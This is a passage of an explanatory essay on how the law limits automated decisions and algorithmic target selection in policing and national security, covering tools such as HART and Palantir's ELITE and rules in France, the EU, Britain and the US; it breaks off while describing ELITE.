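# Limits on automated decisions and the use of algorithms to choose targets in policing and national security

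## From data to action: where an algorithm can enter and what the law first limited

Police forces, border agencies, intelligence services and armed forces all choose targets, meaning the people, vehicles, places or objects they will investigate, stop, arrest or attack. Many now use algorithms for part of this work. Software may combine records from several databases, estimate how likely each person is to commit an offence, or rank suspects. The agencies generally accept that a machine should not make the final decision about a person, and European countries have had legal rules to that effect since France adopted the first in the late 1970s. Those rules concern solely automated decisions, in which no human has a meaningful part. Most of what an algorithm does for a police force happens before anyone makes a decision.

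### One arrest, step by step

The Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) is a useful example because researchers have published a good deal about how it worked. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, developed it with statisticians at the University of Cambridge to forecast whether an arrested person would offend again. People classed as moderate risk could then get a place on a rehabilitation programme. *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law* (Lynskey, 2019) describes the tool in enough detail to follow one suspect through it.

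When officers arrest a man and bring him to the station, a custody officer first records who he is, where he lives and what he is accused of. Elsewhere, a camera or number-plate reader may collect the data with nobody present. Software then quickly links the new entry to other records. People choose beforehand which records to link, and that choice can be contentious. Of the 34 predictors HART used, 29 described the suspect's offending history, and the other five were his age, his gender, two forms of his postcode and the number of police intelligence reports about him. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported that the postcode data came from a tool sold by Experian, a commercial data broker, whose profiles included categories such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth".

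The next step is scoring, in which a tool gives a person or thing a number that expresses likelihood or risk. HART's designers built its model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. The software applied that model to each new suspect's 34 values, and nobody at the station took part in the calculation.

A score has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. An agency can rank everyone by score and start at the top, or it can set a threshold and have the tool flag every case above it for someone to look at. HART instead sorted suspects into risk classes. Software does the sorting by rules that people set in advance and that apply to everyone. HART's designers, for instance, decided that overestimating a suspect's risk was more tolerable than underestimating it, and built the model accordingly.

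The next step is human review. The custody officer considers the forecast alongside whatever else is known about the man, and may disagree with it. The last step is action, which here means offering him a place on the programme or not. Durham's system was designed to leave both steps to the officer. Other systems can go straight from flag to action, as when a carrier turns a passenger away because her name is on a blacklist.

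### Deciding, prioritising and identifying

HART helped an officer with a decision about one person who was already in the cells. Much police software has a different job.

Some algorithms prioritise targets that an agency already knows, so that staff deal with some of them first. The Chicago police analysed the networks of people they had arrested, estimated each individual's likelihood of involvement in serious crime, and drew up a "heat list" of names. Algorithms can also prioritise places. PredPol, a commercial product used by more than sixty US police departments according to Lynskey, forecast where crime would occur from only three variables: the type, location and time of past offences. Its developers borrowed the idea from seismology. Burglaries tend to occur soon after and close to earlier burglaries, as aftershocks do after an earthquake.

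Target identification means searching data for targets the agency did not know about. German police forces increasingly buy software to do this. In *Die Vermessung des Verdachts*, Trapp (2026) describes systems such as Gotham, made by the American company Palantir, which are meant to find in seconds connections hidden across millions of records. Trapp asks what changes when software helps determine what the state sees in the first place.

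Errors in ranking and errors in identification affect different people in different ways. A bad ranking sends officers to the wrong known suspect first, but they can check the score against the file they have on him. If the algorithm instead identifies the wrong person, it brings police attention to somebody who had none, and the reviewing officer may have little to go on except the output that produced the name.

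The three activities can overlap in a single tool. Chicago police planned to send everyone on the city's heat list a letter warning of the charges they might face if they committed crimes. If an officer considered each name before the letter went out, the list was a form of prioritisation and the officer made the decision. If the letters had gone automatically to everyone above a threshold, the ranking would have been the decision, regardless of what the department called it.

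### Reading a tool's errors

A few measures describe how well any of these tools performs. In an invented population of 1,000 people, 50 are of the kind the tool is meant to identify, so the base rate, which is their share of the population, is 5 per cent. The tool scores all 1,000 people and flags those who score above its threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really what the tool is looking for | 40 | 10 | 50 |
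| Not what the tool is looking for | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The tool caught 40 of the 50 real cases, so its recall is 80 per cent. The 95 people it wrongly flagged are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct, here 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent. An officer who follows up every flag will find that about seven in ten are wrong, even though the tool wrongly flags only one innocent person in ten. This happens because the base rate is low. Innocent people outnumber real cases nineteen to one, and the ratio grows as real cases get rarer.

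Moving the threshold improves one measure and worsens the other. Suppose that a higher threshold leaves 50 flags, 25 of them correct. Precision rises to 50 per cent and recall falls to 50 per cent, so fewer innocent people are flagged but half of the real cases are missed. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to a flagged person and how much harm a missed case causes, and no calculation can settle that choice.

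Accuracy, the figure that vendors and newspapers tend to quote, is the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly. In the table it is 89.5 per cent, but a tool that flagged nobody would score 95 per cent. Lynskey reports that HART's accuracy was 62.8 per cent, down from an estimate of 68.5 per cent when it was built. Neither figure shows who was misclassified. The rate of the most dangerous mistake, calling a high-risk offender low-risk, had stayed constant, and the tool erred mainly by overestimating risk, as its designers intended. The researchers who studied HART conceded that if its forecasts were decisive, the police would arguably be treating an unacceptable number of low- and medium-risk people as high-risk.

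### The French law of 1978

The first rule against automated decisions arose from a dispute over linking records. Early in 1974 the French press and public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a government project to give each person a single identifier across all public registers and files. The prime minister banned new links between files without his authorisation, and the government set up a commission to propose safeguards.

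The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for actual infringements of liberty by computer and found few. It was more worried about the future. It observed that computers had a reputation for never being wrong and that officials would usually have an interest in invoking their authority. Yet a program, it noted, could carry a biased or legally dubious inference through to the end, unable to be surprised by it. The commission also feared that computing would sort people and situations into categories too coarse for them. It concluded that people should use a computer to inform and prepare a decision and then exercise their own judgement, except where the decision had to be automatic in any case. It considered relying entirely on the machine to judge human situations an abdication. A bill before the Sénat, critical of the government's bill, warned more bluntly that computing could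 give a stereotyped and false image of a person and could serve a police state.

Parliament turned this into article 2 of the data law, whose final text is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under article 2, a court decision that involved an assessment of human conduct could not rest on an automated profile of the person at all. An administrative or private decision of the same kind could not rest solely on such a profile, so an administrative authority could use one if it also had another ground. Forty years later, Forteza (2018) restated both rules in updated language in *Amendement n° CL104*.

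Article 2 did not restrict the making of a profile or a ranked list, but other parts of the law came closer to doing so. The government needed a reasoned opinion from a new data authority, the CNIL, before it set up most systems that processed personal records, so the CNIL could object to a tool long before anyone acted on its output. In June 1981 it rejected GAMIN. The journal article *Le système GAMIN* describes how this system automatically processed infants' health certificates to build a file of children "at risk". Article 3 went further and gave everyone the right to know and contest both the information and the reasoning in automated processing whose results an organisation used against them.

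Article 3, the one provision aimed at the reasoning behind a decision, might have opened up the scoring stage to challenge. Noé Wagener, a professor of public law, traces its later history in an essay in Réveillère's *Journée sur les algorithmes d'aide à la décision publique* (2023). In 1986 the CNIL relied on it to make two local authorities publish the scales they used to allocate social aid and housing. In 1988 it asked for a systematic record of the search criteria and programmed reasoning in a health-insurance system, so that they could be checked later. The CNIL then used the article less and less, and by about 2000 had stopped mentioning it. A 2004 reform narrowed the right, so that people could ask only about the logic behind a decision that had legal effects.

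Security agencies had lighter duties from the start. For files concerning state security, defence and public security, the 1978 law let the government omit some details from its application to the CNIL and decide by decree not to publish the act that created the file. A person who wanted to see such a file could only ask the CNIL to send one of its members to inspect it, and was told afterwards that the checks had taken place.

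### The European directives of 1995 and 2016

The European Community took up the French idea in article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, quotes two fears from the European Commission's drafting papers. In 1990 the Commission worried that people would lose any influence over institutions that made decisions about them based solely on a "data shadow". In 1992 it worried that officials might give a machine's result too much weight, because it looks objective and incontrovertible, and abdicate their responsibility. The French commission had raised this second fear in 1975. It applies even without full automation, because an official can defer to a machine while formally remaining in charge.

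Article 15 nonetheless applied only to full automation. It gave people a right not to be subject to a decision if the decision had legal or otherwise significant effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing served to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability or conduct. All of these conditions had to be met. Bygrave distinguishes making a profile from applying it, whether to search for people who fit it or to make a decision about someone, and notes that article 15 on its face restricted only the application.

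The Commission interpreted the principle a little more strictly. In its 1992 commentary, it wrote that an employer would breach the principle by using software to rank job applicants in order of preference solely on the basis of a personality test, so producing a ranked list could itself be a breach. But this remark concerned an earlier draft, and the article as adopted does not mention ranking.

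None of this had much direct force for the police. Lynskey points out that before 2016 no EU law governed how police forces handled personal data for domestic purposes. *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), usually called the Law Enforcement Directive, filled the gap. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state may lift the prohibition by passing a law with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.

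Article 11 addresses concerns particular to policing in two ways. It is a prohibition, whereas article 15 gave people a right they might never think to use. It also has no exception for consent, because a suspect is in no position to refuse the police. Its third paragraph reaches beyond decisions to profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. It bans profiling that results in discrimination on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion or political opinion, whether or not a human decides afterwards. The directive's general rules also cover the steps before a decision. Collecting, combining and consulting personal data all count as processing, which must have a basis in law and be necessary for a police task.

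Within those bounds, an agency may score and rank as it likes, provided that a person really decides. In Lynskey's analysis of HART, article 11 does not apply if the custody officer exercises judgement, because the decision is then not solely automated and the forecast is at most an interim step that informs it. The prohibition therefore covers something police forces seldom do. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. This guidance from the British data regulator has been under review since the law changed in June 2025. The directive does not apply to intelligence services acting for national security, because it excludes activities outside the scope of EU law.

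## Why agencies reject automatic decisions but ask for ranked targets

Many agencies would probably leave the final decision to a person even if no law required it. Police and intelligence staff tend to tell researchers that they want software to help with sorting and searching but insist that a human make the decision, and they have practical reasons for both.

### The Australian interviews

For *Making Sense of Big Data for Security*, Chan and Bennett Moses (2016) held 31 interviews with 38 people in Australian law enforcement and national security. They asked what these people expected from "Big Data", a loose term for very large, varied datasets and the techniques for analysing them. Nineteen interviewees worked in operational organisations, seven in technical organisations and twelve in policy organisations, including oversight agencies.

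The sample was not random, and Chan and Bennett Moses call their results indicative. Despite their requests, most of the operational interviewees were managers or more senior, so the study has little from the staff who would work through a ranked list every day. More than half of the security agents said they were not yet using Big Data, whatever they took the term to mean. The interviews therefore mostly record managers' hopes and fears about tools they had not tried, which they often pictured as a better Google or as IBM's question-answering system Watson.

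Operational staff used data mainly to investigate individuals. Only one participant mentioned identifying trends as a current use, and almost nobody wanted data with the names removed. One official imagined having a thousand pieces of information and wanted a tool that would understand the context and tell staff to "do this one first, this one second, this one third". Such a tool would rank information rather than people, but where most of the information concerns identified individuals, it would largely rank those individuals too.

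Another official wanted to use an algorithm to identify targets. Analysts would look for patterns in what terrorist suspects had done in the past, turn these into an algorithm and run it across all the agencies' systems, where it might find targets nobody had known about. The official said no agency could do this yet, although the information probably existed. A participant from an intelligence organisation said the agency currently "joined the dots" by starting from a lead and opening data only when the lead gave it cause. Under a Big Data model, it would hold all the data all the time and search constantly for anomalies and red flags. Most of the others had more modest wishes, such as being able to type in a name and search every database at once.

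The same group resisted full automation. One operational participant said a system should show near hits and suggest associations, "but a person makes the decision". Another, who said "Not in my lifetime", was wary of relying on anything computer-generated to understand a person's intent.

Agencies were not always so cautious. A technologist whose organisation built counter-terrorism software recalled that in its first three or four years, clients most often asked for some version of a "find terrorist" button. The technologist thought such a button was far from possible or desirable, and worried that software companies would oversell their products to agencies too willing to believe them. Chan and Bennett Moses suggest that expectations may since have become more realistic. If so, agencies became cautious partly because earlier tools were limited, and better tools could make them less cautious.

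When the interviewers asked about risks, participants most often named privacy, misuse of data and misplaced trust in technology or algorithms. Only one of the 38, from the policy group, raised discrimination. That is striking because participants wanted algorithms to help choose targets, and police records reflect where officers have looked as well as who has offended.

### Reasons for wanting both

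The simplest reason agencies ask for ranked targets is volume. Operational staff wanted more data but worried about being overwhelmed by it. An agency that receives more items than its staff can read will leave some unread, and a ranking at least gives it a reason for choosing which ones to read.

Individual casework helps to explain both positions. Four of the seven technical participants spoke of preventive or proactive policing, which would anticipate where trouble might occur. Operational staff were more interested in learning about particular people, so they valued tools that produced names and links. But once they had a name, they could prosecute the person, seek a control order or try to persuade him to stop. Choosing among these options takes knowledge of the case that a score does not contain.

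Agencies can also be blamed for failing to act on a known risk or for acting against the wrong people. One operational participant feared public criticism that "you knew the risk and you did nothing with it". A policy participant worried about acting on a false positive and "catching totally innocent people". Ranking offers some protection from the first criticism, because the agency can show that it dealt with the most serious cases first. If a person makes the decision, the agency also has some defence against the second, since somebody checked the case before anyone acted.

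These protections can work against each other. Once a tool has flagged a man, the agency has a record that it was warned about him. If an officer dismisses the flag and the man later attacks someone, that record will count against the officer. Following a mistaken flag is likely to harm the officer less, particularly if it leads only to discreet further checks. Fear of missing a known risk can therefore make the officer less independent, even though the officer is supposed to prevent false positives.

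Staff also have a personal interest in keeping people in charge. Chan and Bennett Moses note that excessive automation could take jobs and status from current employees, and that it also raises doubts about the quality of decisions.

### British intelligence: flagging without prediction

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, commissioned a study of similar questions from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), draws mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from across the national security community. Babuta and colleagues removed or altered some sensitive content in consultation with their project partners, but they say this did not influence the findings. Because the interviews and focus groups were confidential,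 readers cannot tell how many participants held a given view.

The study gives the case for human judgement more technical support than the Australian officials did. It first cites contrary research since the 1950s, which has repeatedly found that statistical forecasts are more accurate than the unstructured judgement of professionals. But an accuracy rate for a whole group can mislead when an agency assesses one person, and methods that include some professional judgement have assessed the risk of violence better than purely statistical ones.

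Terrorism is even harder to predict. Attacks are rare, so there is little past data to build a model from, and attackers vary so much in background, behaviour and motive that no consistent profile exists. A model may also discard a detail that matters in one case because it was not statistically significant in earlier ones. Babuta and colleagues concluded that trying to predict individual behaviour was neither feasible nor desirable. They recommended "augmented intelligence", in which software gathers information from several sources and flags significant items for human review.

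Software that flags items needs a rule for deciding which ones are significant. If the agency is looking for possible terrorists, that rule depends on the same thin evidence about how terrorists behave as a prediction would. A flag is a weaker claim than a forecast, and the agency should do less in response, but a bad rule will still direct attention to the wrong people.

Babuta and colleagues quote a 2019 review by Lord Anderson, a former independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, who thought behavioural analysis might discover new leads as well as refine the assessment of existing ones. Some of his indicators, such as attempts to obtain firearms or research into methods of attack, pointed to immediate preparation. Others, such as personal frustrations, were more general, and he thought they might be useful for people already under suspicion. Attempts to buy guns give much better grounds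 for a search for unknown people than frustration does.

British agencies wanted such searches despite the doubts about prediction. After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, a joint review by MI5, the domestic security service, and counter-terrorism police called for better use of data to detect activity of concern, including among "previously unknown individuals". Yet Andrew Parker, then head of MI5, said in 2020 that the service would never learn from technology and data what was going on in people's heads. Cressida Dick, who led London's Metropolitan Police, preferred the phrase "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", partly because she thought it was closer to what the public would accept.

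Later evidence comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for government, commissioned the work. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. One warned that being unable to use AI on growing volumes of data could lead to "intelligence failure". This is the Australian fear of missing a threat, applied to institutions.

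The researchers also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an imaginary threat to an election using invented outputs from a plausible machine-learning system. The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They thought its output was useful for triggering an investigation and directing the search for more information, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action. All of them were uncomfortable with models they could not interpret, and they wanted other intelligence to corroborate the results.

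This is better evidence than a general statement that humans should decide, because the officials saw a specific output and still asked for more. But they knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful. The study also excluded operational decisions and the use of AI to justify investigations or warrants, so it provides little evidence of how a busy officer treats a flagged name. The two British studies are not fully independent of each other, since they share an author, Alexander Babuta, and GCHQ helped commission both.

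### What the British public accepts

The public makes a similar distinction. CENTRIC, a British research centre, surveyed 10,114 people aged 14 and over online between April and June 2025. Its *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that 54.9 per cent trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions, but only 36.0 per cent trusted AI to make its own decisions in policing.

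The survey also described 32 possible uses of AI. Of the respondents, 62.4 per cent accepted using it to identify actual or potential perpetrators of child sexual exploitation, and 58.0 per cent accepted using it to identify possible terrorists crossing the border. Only 29.3 per cent accepted automated decisions about criminal suspects and prisoners. Many people, then, will accept the use of AI to search for suspects, at least for very serious crimes, but reject automated decisions about what happens to them.

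Respondents wanted independent oversight even when a human made the final decision. Demand for it was strongest, at 63.7 per cent, for AI that automatically reviews evidence, even though in the scenario they read, the software summarised the case file and solicitors then decided whether to charge the suspect. Overall, respondents worried most that the police would blame AI when something went wrong. About three-quarters wanted a mandatory accountability process before the police deploy AI, and fewer than a fifth thought existing accountability was sufficient.

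Their next greatest worry was that errors and biases would harm particular groups, which only one of the 38 Australian participants mentioned. The comparison is rough because the studies took place in different countries about a decade apart, and the British respondents rated risks the researchers had listed, whereas the Australians had to think of their own. Still, it suggests that officials may overlook a problem that matters a lot to the people they police.

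Research on the intelligence agencies supports the same conclusion. Powell, Oswald and Janjeva (2025), in *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, combined a citizens' panel with a survey. The polling company Savanta interviewed 3,035 adults in October and November 2024, with an extra sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24 (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025). Powell and colleagues found strong overall support for processing data for national security. The public did not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy.

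Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns* reports that 61 per cent of respondents understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all. So the surveys can show what people want in principle, but they are weak evidence that people would approve of a particular tool if they knew how it worked.

### Sound judgement or a cheap concession?

On a favourable reading, agencies insist on human decisions because their staff understand what software cannot do. The evidence for this is fairly good where the consequences are serious. Data about behaviour often leaves intent unclear, attacks are too rare for reliable individual forecasts, and the officials in the Turing Institute exercise asked for corroboration before acting.

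The same reasoning, however, should make agencies cautious about using software to identify targets. If software cannot tell which known suspect intends violence, it is unlikely to do better with millions of strangers. This argument counts against the Australian official's hope of running a pattern drawn from past terrorists across every system. Defenders can reply that a flag just starts an inquiry and that a human reviewer will catch the mistakes, but this holds only if the reviewer has other information to check the flag against and the inquiry itself does little harm to the person flagged.

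Critics can offer a less flattering explanation. An agency may give up little by refusing automatic decisions, because the ranking already determines who gets attention. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 cases and staff have time to examine 50. A person decides what to do about each of those 50, but nobody examines the other 950. If a real threat is ranked 400th, requiring a human decision does not help staff find it.

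GCHQ's bulk interception of communications already worked somewhat like this in 2016, according to Babuta and colleagues. Automated filters discarded the traffic least likely to be useful, queries selected from what remained, and analysts examined only the results they thought most promising. Analysts still exercised judgement, but only over a small share of the traffic. This benefits the many people whose messages nobody reads. However, Hughes and colleagues warn that an AI tool tuned to familiar patterns will send analysts back to the same data and leave other data unsearched.

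Human judgement can still be useful when an algorithm ranks the cases. Staff with too many cases have always had to take some first, whether by date, by habit or on a hunch, and an algorithm may well choose the order better. But Hughes and colleagues point out that checking AI outputs by hand could use up the time that the software saved. An agency that takes review seriously gives up some of the speed it bought the tool for.

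Agencies can nonetheless keep the rule that a person makes each decision while giving that person less and less time to review the case. If staff have 50 hours to review 50 flags, each flag gets an hour. If a new tool produces 500 flags and the staff does not grow, each gets six minutes. Computer Weekly reports that Brian Leveson, Britain's investigatory powers commissioner, has warned that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was previously possible. Babuta and colleagues add that staff may defer to the software until the decision is automated in practice, a risk that experiments on machine advice have examined directly.

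Officials appear sincere in wanting more than an algorithm's output before they do something serious to a person, so the favourable reading is better supported for decisions to act. The critical reading is better supported for the earlier choice of whom to examine. The interviews record much less concern about whom the software brings to officials' notice or leaves out, and the near silence on discrimination fits that pattern. An agency could test its own position by recording how often reviewers reject a flag and what else they consult, and by having staff regularly examine a random sample of the cases the tool ranked too low for anyone to see.

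## Deciding whether a tool takes the decision

An officer's signature does not prove that the officer took the decision. British, European and American rules all allow for this to some extent, but they draw the line in different places, so the same tool may need safeguards in one country and none in another. A reviewer can apply the tests in this order:

1. Which rules apply? The answer depends on the agency's purpose as well as its country.
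2. What decision or action follows from the tool's output, and whom does it affect?
3. How serious is that effect?
4. What did a person contribute, and how much did the output determine?
5. Did the tool use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin?
6. What must the agency do as a result, and does an exception apply?

One tool can feed several decisions, and the reviewer should go through the list for each. For example, officers may accept a tool's list of names without thinking, then think hard before arresting someone on it.

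### British police

British police once could not take a significant decision by solely automated means unless a law required or authorised it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that rule with sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Police may now automate such decisions if they provide safeguards, and a ban remains only for decisions that draw on sensitive data. The government's guidance on the 2025 Act calls the parallel change for other organisations "more permissive", and the new police rules are also more permissive than the old ones.

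Under section 50A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It is significant if it has an adverse legal effect on the person or a similarly significant adverse effect. The word "adverse" appears only in the police version. If software automatically closed every case with a low score, it would therefore not be taking a significant decision about the suspects it cleared, though the victims might argue that it had taken a significant decision about them.

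Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone assessing human involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Heavy reliance on a profile therefore counts against the agency but is not decisive. For HART, Durham's risk tool, the force would have to consider how much the forecast contributed to the decision, not only whether the custody officer was free to disagree with it. If officers refused the rehabilitation programme to nearly everyone the tool classed as high-risk, and their notes gave no other reason, the force would struggle to show that they had been meaningfully involved.

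Section 50D lets the Secretary of State change this test by making regulations that declare whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. The regulations can amend section 50A, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. A minister could use this power to rule out a token check or to declare a brief one sufficient.

Section 50B sets the stricter rule for sensitive data, which includes data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious belief, data about health, and biometric data used to identify someone. If a significant decision rests even partly on such data, a force may take it by solely automated means only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or the law requires or authorises the decision. The rule would apply to a decision based on a face-recognition match. Police can seldom rely on consent, since few suspects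 are free to refuse. The legal condition is looser than the one for other organisations, which must also show a substantial public interest, although other parts of the Act limit when police may use sensitive data at all.

When the police automate a significant decision, section 50C requires the force to have safeguards that inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the outcome.

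A force can drop all four if it needs to for one of five reasons, which include protecting an investigation, preventing or detecting crime, and safeguarding national security. Someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, and their involvement must be meaningful, judged in the same way as before. Suppose software adds a driver to a list of people whom patrols must stop, and nobody checks the entry. The force relies on the exemption because telling her might alert a suspect. A patrol may well stop her before anyone has looked at the case, so reconsidering the decision can only prevent another stop. She may never learn that software put her on the list. The force then has to find its own mistake, because the person most likely to notice it does not know there is anything to contest.

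The force can use the exemption only when it is necessary for one of the listed reasons, so convenience is not enough. The exemption also does not lift the ban on automated decisions that use sensitive data.

### British intelligence services

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ come under Part 4 of the 2018 Act, where sections 96 and 97 require much less human involvement. Section 96 forbids decisions that significantly affect a person if they are based on "entirely automated" processing, except where the law requires or authorises the decision, the person has consented to it, or it is one of certain decisions about contracts. When a service relies on the first exception, section 97 generally entitles the person to be told about the decision and to ask for it to be reconsidered.

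The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a definition under which processing is entirely automated only if nobody has a chance to approve, refuse or affect the decision at any stage. A person with that chance need not use it, so a decision falls outside section 96 even if an analyst who could reject flags approves every one without reading it. The same conduct in a police station would probably fail the test in section 50A.

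The services can also set aside both sections where national security requires it, and the 2025 Act lets ministers designate some joint work by police and intelligence services as Part 4 processing. A reviewer of a shared counter-terrorism tool should therefore find out which Part governs it before asking how carefully anyone checks its output.

### The European Union after SCHUFA

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive still prohibits significant decisions taken solely by automated means, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards. Even then, the police may base such a decision on sensitive data only if suitable measures protect the person.

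The directive does not specify how much human involvement is enough. In their guidelines on the matching rule in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, Europe's data protection authorities say that a token gesture does not count and that the person checking the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. Article 11 uses almost the same words as the GDPR rule, and it makes little sense to read it more loosely when the decision may lead to an arrest.

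A case about credit scores raised a harder problem. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. A bank turned down an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the bank took the decision and that it only supplied information.

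The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice gave "decision" a broad meaning partly to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the company that knew how the score worked would not have to explain it, and the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which might not know.

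The SCHUFA ruling matters to police because it shifts attention from the final decision to the score that precedes it. Lynskey's analysis of HART treats a forecast as an interim step as long as an officer exercises judgement. After SCHUFA, the label "interim" is less useful, and a court may examine how far the later decision depended on the score.

The ruling does not automatically extend to policing, however. It interprets the GDPR, which does not apply when police process data to prevent or prosecute crime, and the Court did not consider article 11. Its reasoning about a gap in protection is also weaker in policing. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the directive's right of access includes nothing equivalent, so a division of labour does not deprive suspects of that right.

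The facts will often differ too, since many forces produce and use their own scores and there is no outside company to disclaim responsibility. The closest parallel would be a national analysis unit that sends risk scores to local forces, whose officers nearly always stop the people with the highest scores. The unit could then say that it only supplied information, as SCHUFA did, and the officers might be unable to explain why they had been sent a particular name.

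The effect on the person is probably a greater obstacle. In SCHUFA, a poor credit score led almost directly to a refusal, whereas a high police score may lead only to an analyst reading a file, which may not affect the person seriously enough for article 11 to apply. The argument from SCHUFA is therefore stronger where a score regularly leads to stops, searches or arrests than where it only determines the order in which staff open files.

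The Court did not say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score, and the rate at which officers agree with the score will not settle it. Suppose a unit passes on 200 names and officers stop 194 of them. The officers may have deferred to the score, or checked each name and found good reasons to agree. To show that they checked, an agency will need records of what the officers consulted and why they acted.

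### The American "principal basis" test

US federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued it in April 2025. The memo does not bind city or state police.

Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on listed interests, including civil rights, civil liberties, privacy, and health and safety. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden administration's earlier memo used the "principal basis" wording for AI that affected people's rights.

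Vought states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the test does not require the machine to act alone. The test refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can presumably have more than one, and the software's output may still count as one when an officer also has reasons of their own. But according to a footnote, AI can form part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for what the agency does.

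The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact. In law enforcement these include producing risk assessments about individuals, identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime and tracking people's physical location. The presumption also covers risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking access to the United States, including those related to detention. To overcome the presumption, an official must document why the use does not meet the definition and notify the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, as far as law and policy allow.

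Most of the memo's protections for the public apply only if a use is classified as high-impact. For those uses, the agency must test the tool before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also consult users and the public, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact function that doesn't meet the requirements.

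The memo has several exceptions. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact requirements, and the memo does not cover AI used as part of a national security system. A chief AI officer can approve a pilot of limited scale and duration, or waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, whereas the British and EU rules can apply to any automated processing of personal data.

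A later document, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), helps to explain what "principal basis" means. In it, the director of the federal personnel office advised agencies in August 2026 to establish what actually justifies a decision. The AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion from it, but it is one if officials merely ratify the output, even though a person formally approves each result. Kupor wrote the advice for recruitment, after consulting OMB, and it is not an official OMB ruling. Still, an agency should arguably need evidence of human judgement at least as good to arrest someone as to reject a job applicant.

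| | British police | British intelligence services | EU police | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Sections 50A to 50D | Sections 96 and 97 | Article 11 | M-25-21 |
| Effect on the person | Adverse legal effect, or similarly significant adverse effect | Legal or other significant effect | Adverse legal effect, or other significant effect | Legal, material, binding or significant effect on a listed interest |
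| What brings a tool under the rule | No meaningful human involvement | No opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence the decision | No real human part in the decision; possibly also a score that others draw strongly on | AI output is a principal basis, with or without human oversight |
| What follows | Four safeguards; a ban if the decision uses sensitive data, unless there is explicit consent or legal authority | A ban, unless there is legal authority, consent or a contract | A ban, unless a law authorises the decision with safeguards | Minimum risk management practices |
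| Main exceptions | Human reconsideration afterwards can replace the safeguards | National security | Activities outside EU law, including national security | Intelligence agencies, national security systems, pilots and waivers |

### One tool under three sets of rules

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir tool called Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, or ELITE, to find people it may deport. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that ELITE comes as standard on the phone issued to every deportation officer. Two official descriptions of ELITE differ so much that a reader could think they describe separate products.

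The first is its user guide, which 404 Media made public in January 2026 in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump's Abusive Removal Campaign* (Feng and Stanley, 2026) quotes the guide's description of ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets through advanced analytics". Officers see potential targets on a map and can open a file on each one, with a name, photograph and date of birth. An "address confidence score" estimates how likely the person is to live at the address shown. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project adds that officers can export lists of targets and view a heat map, and that, according to the guide, they may need to turn off normal safeguards during "special operations" against predefined groups.

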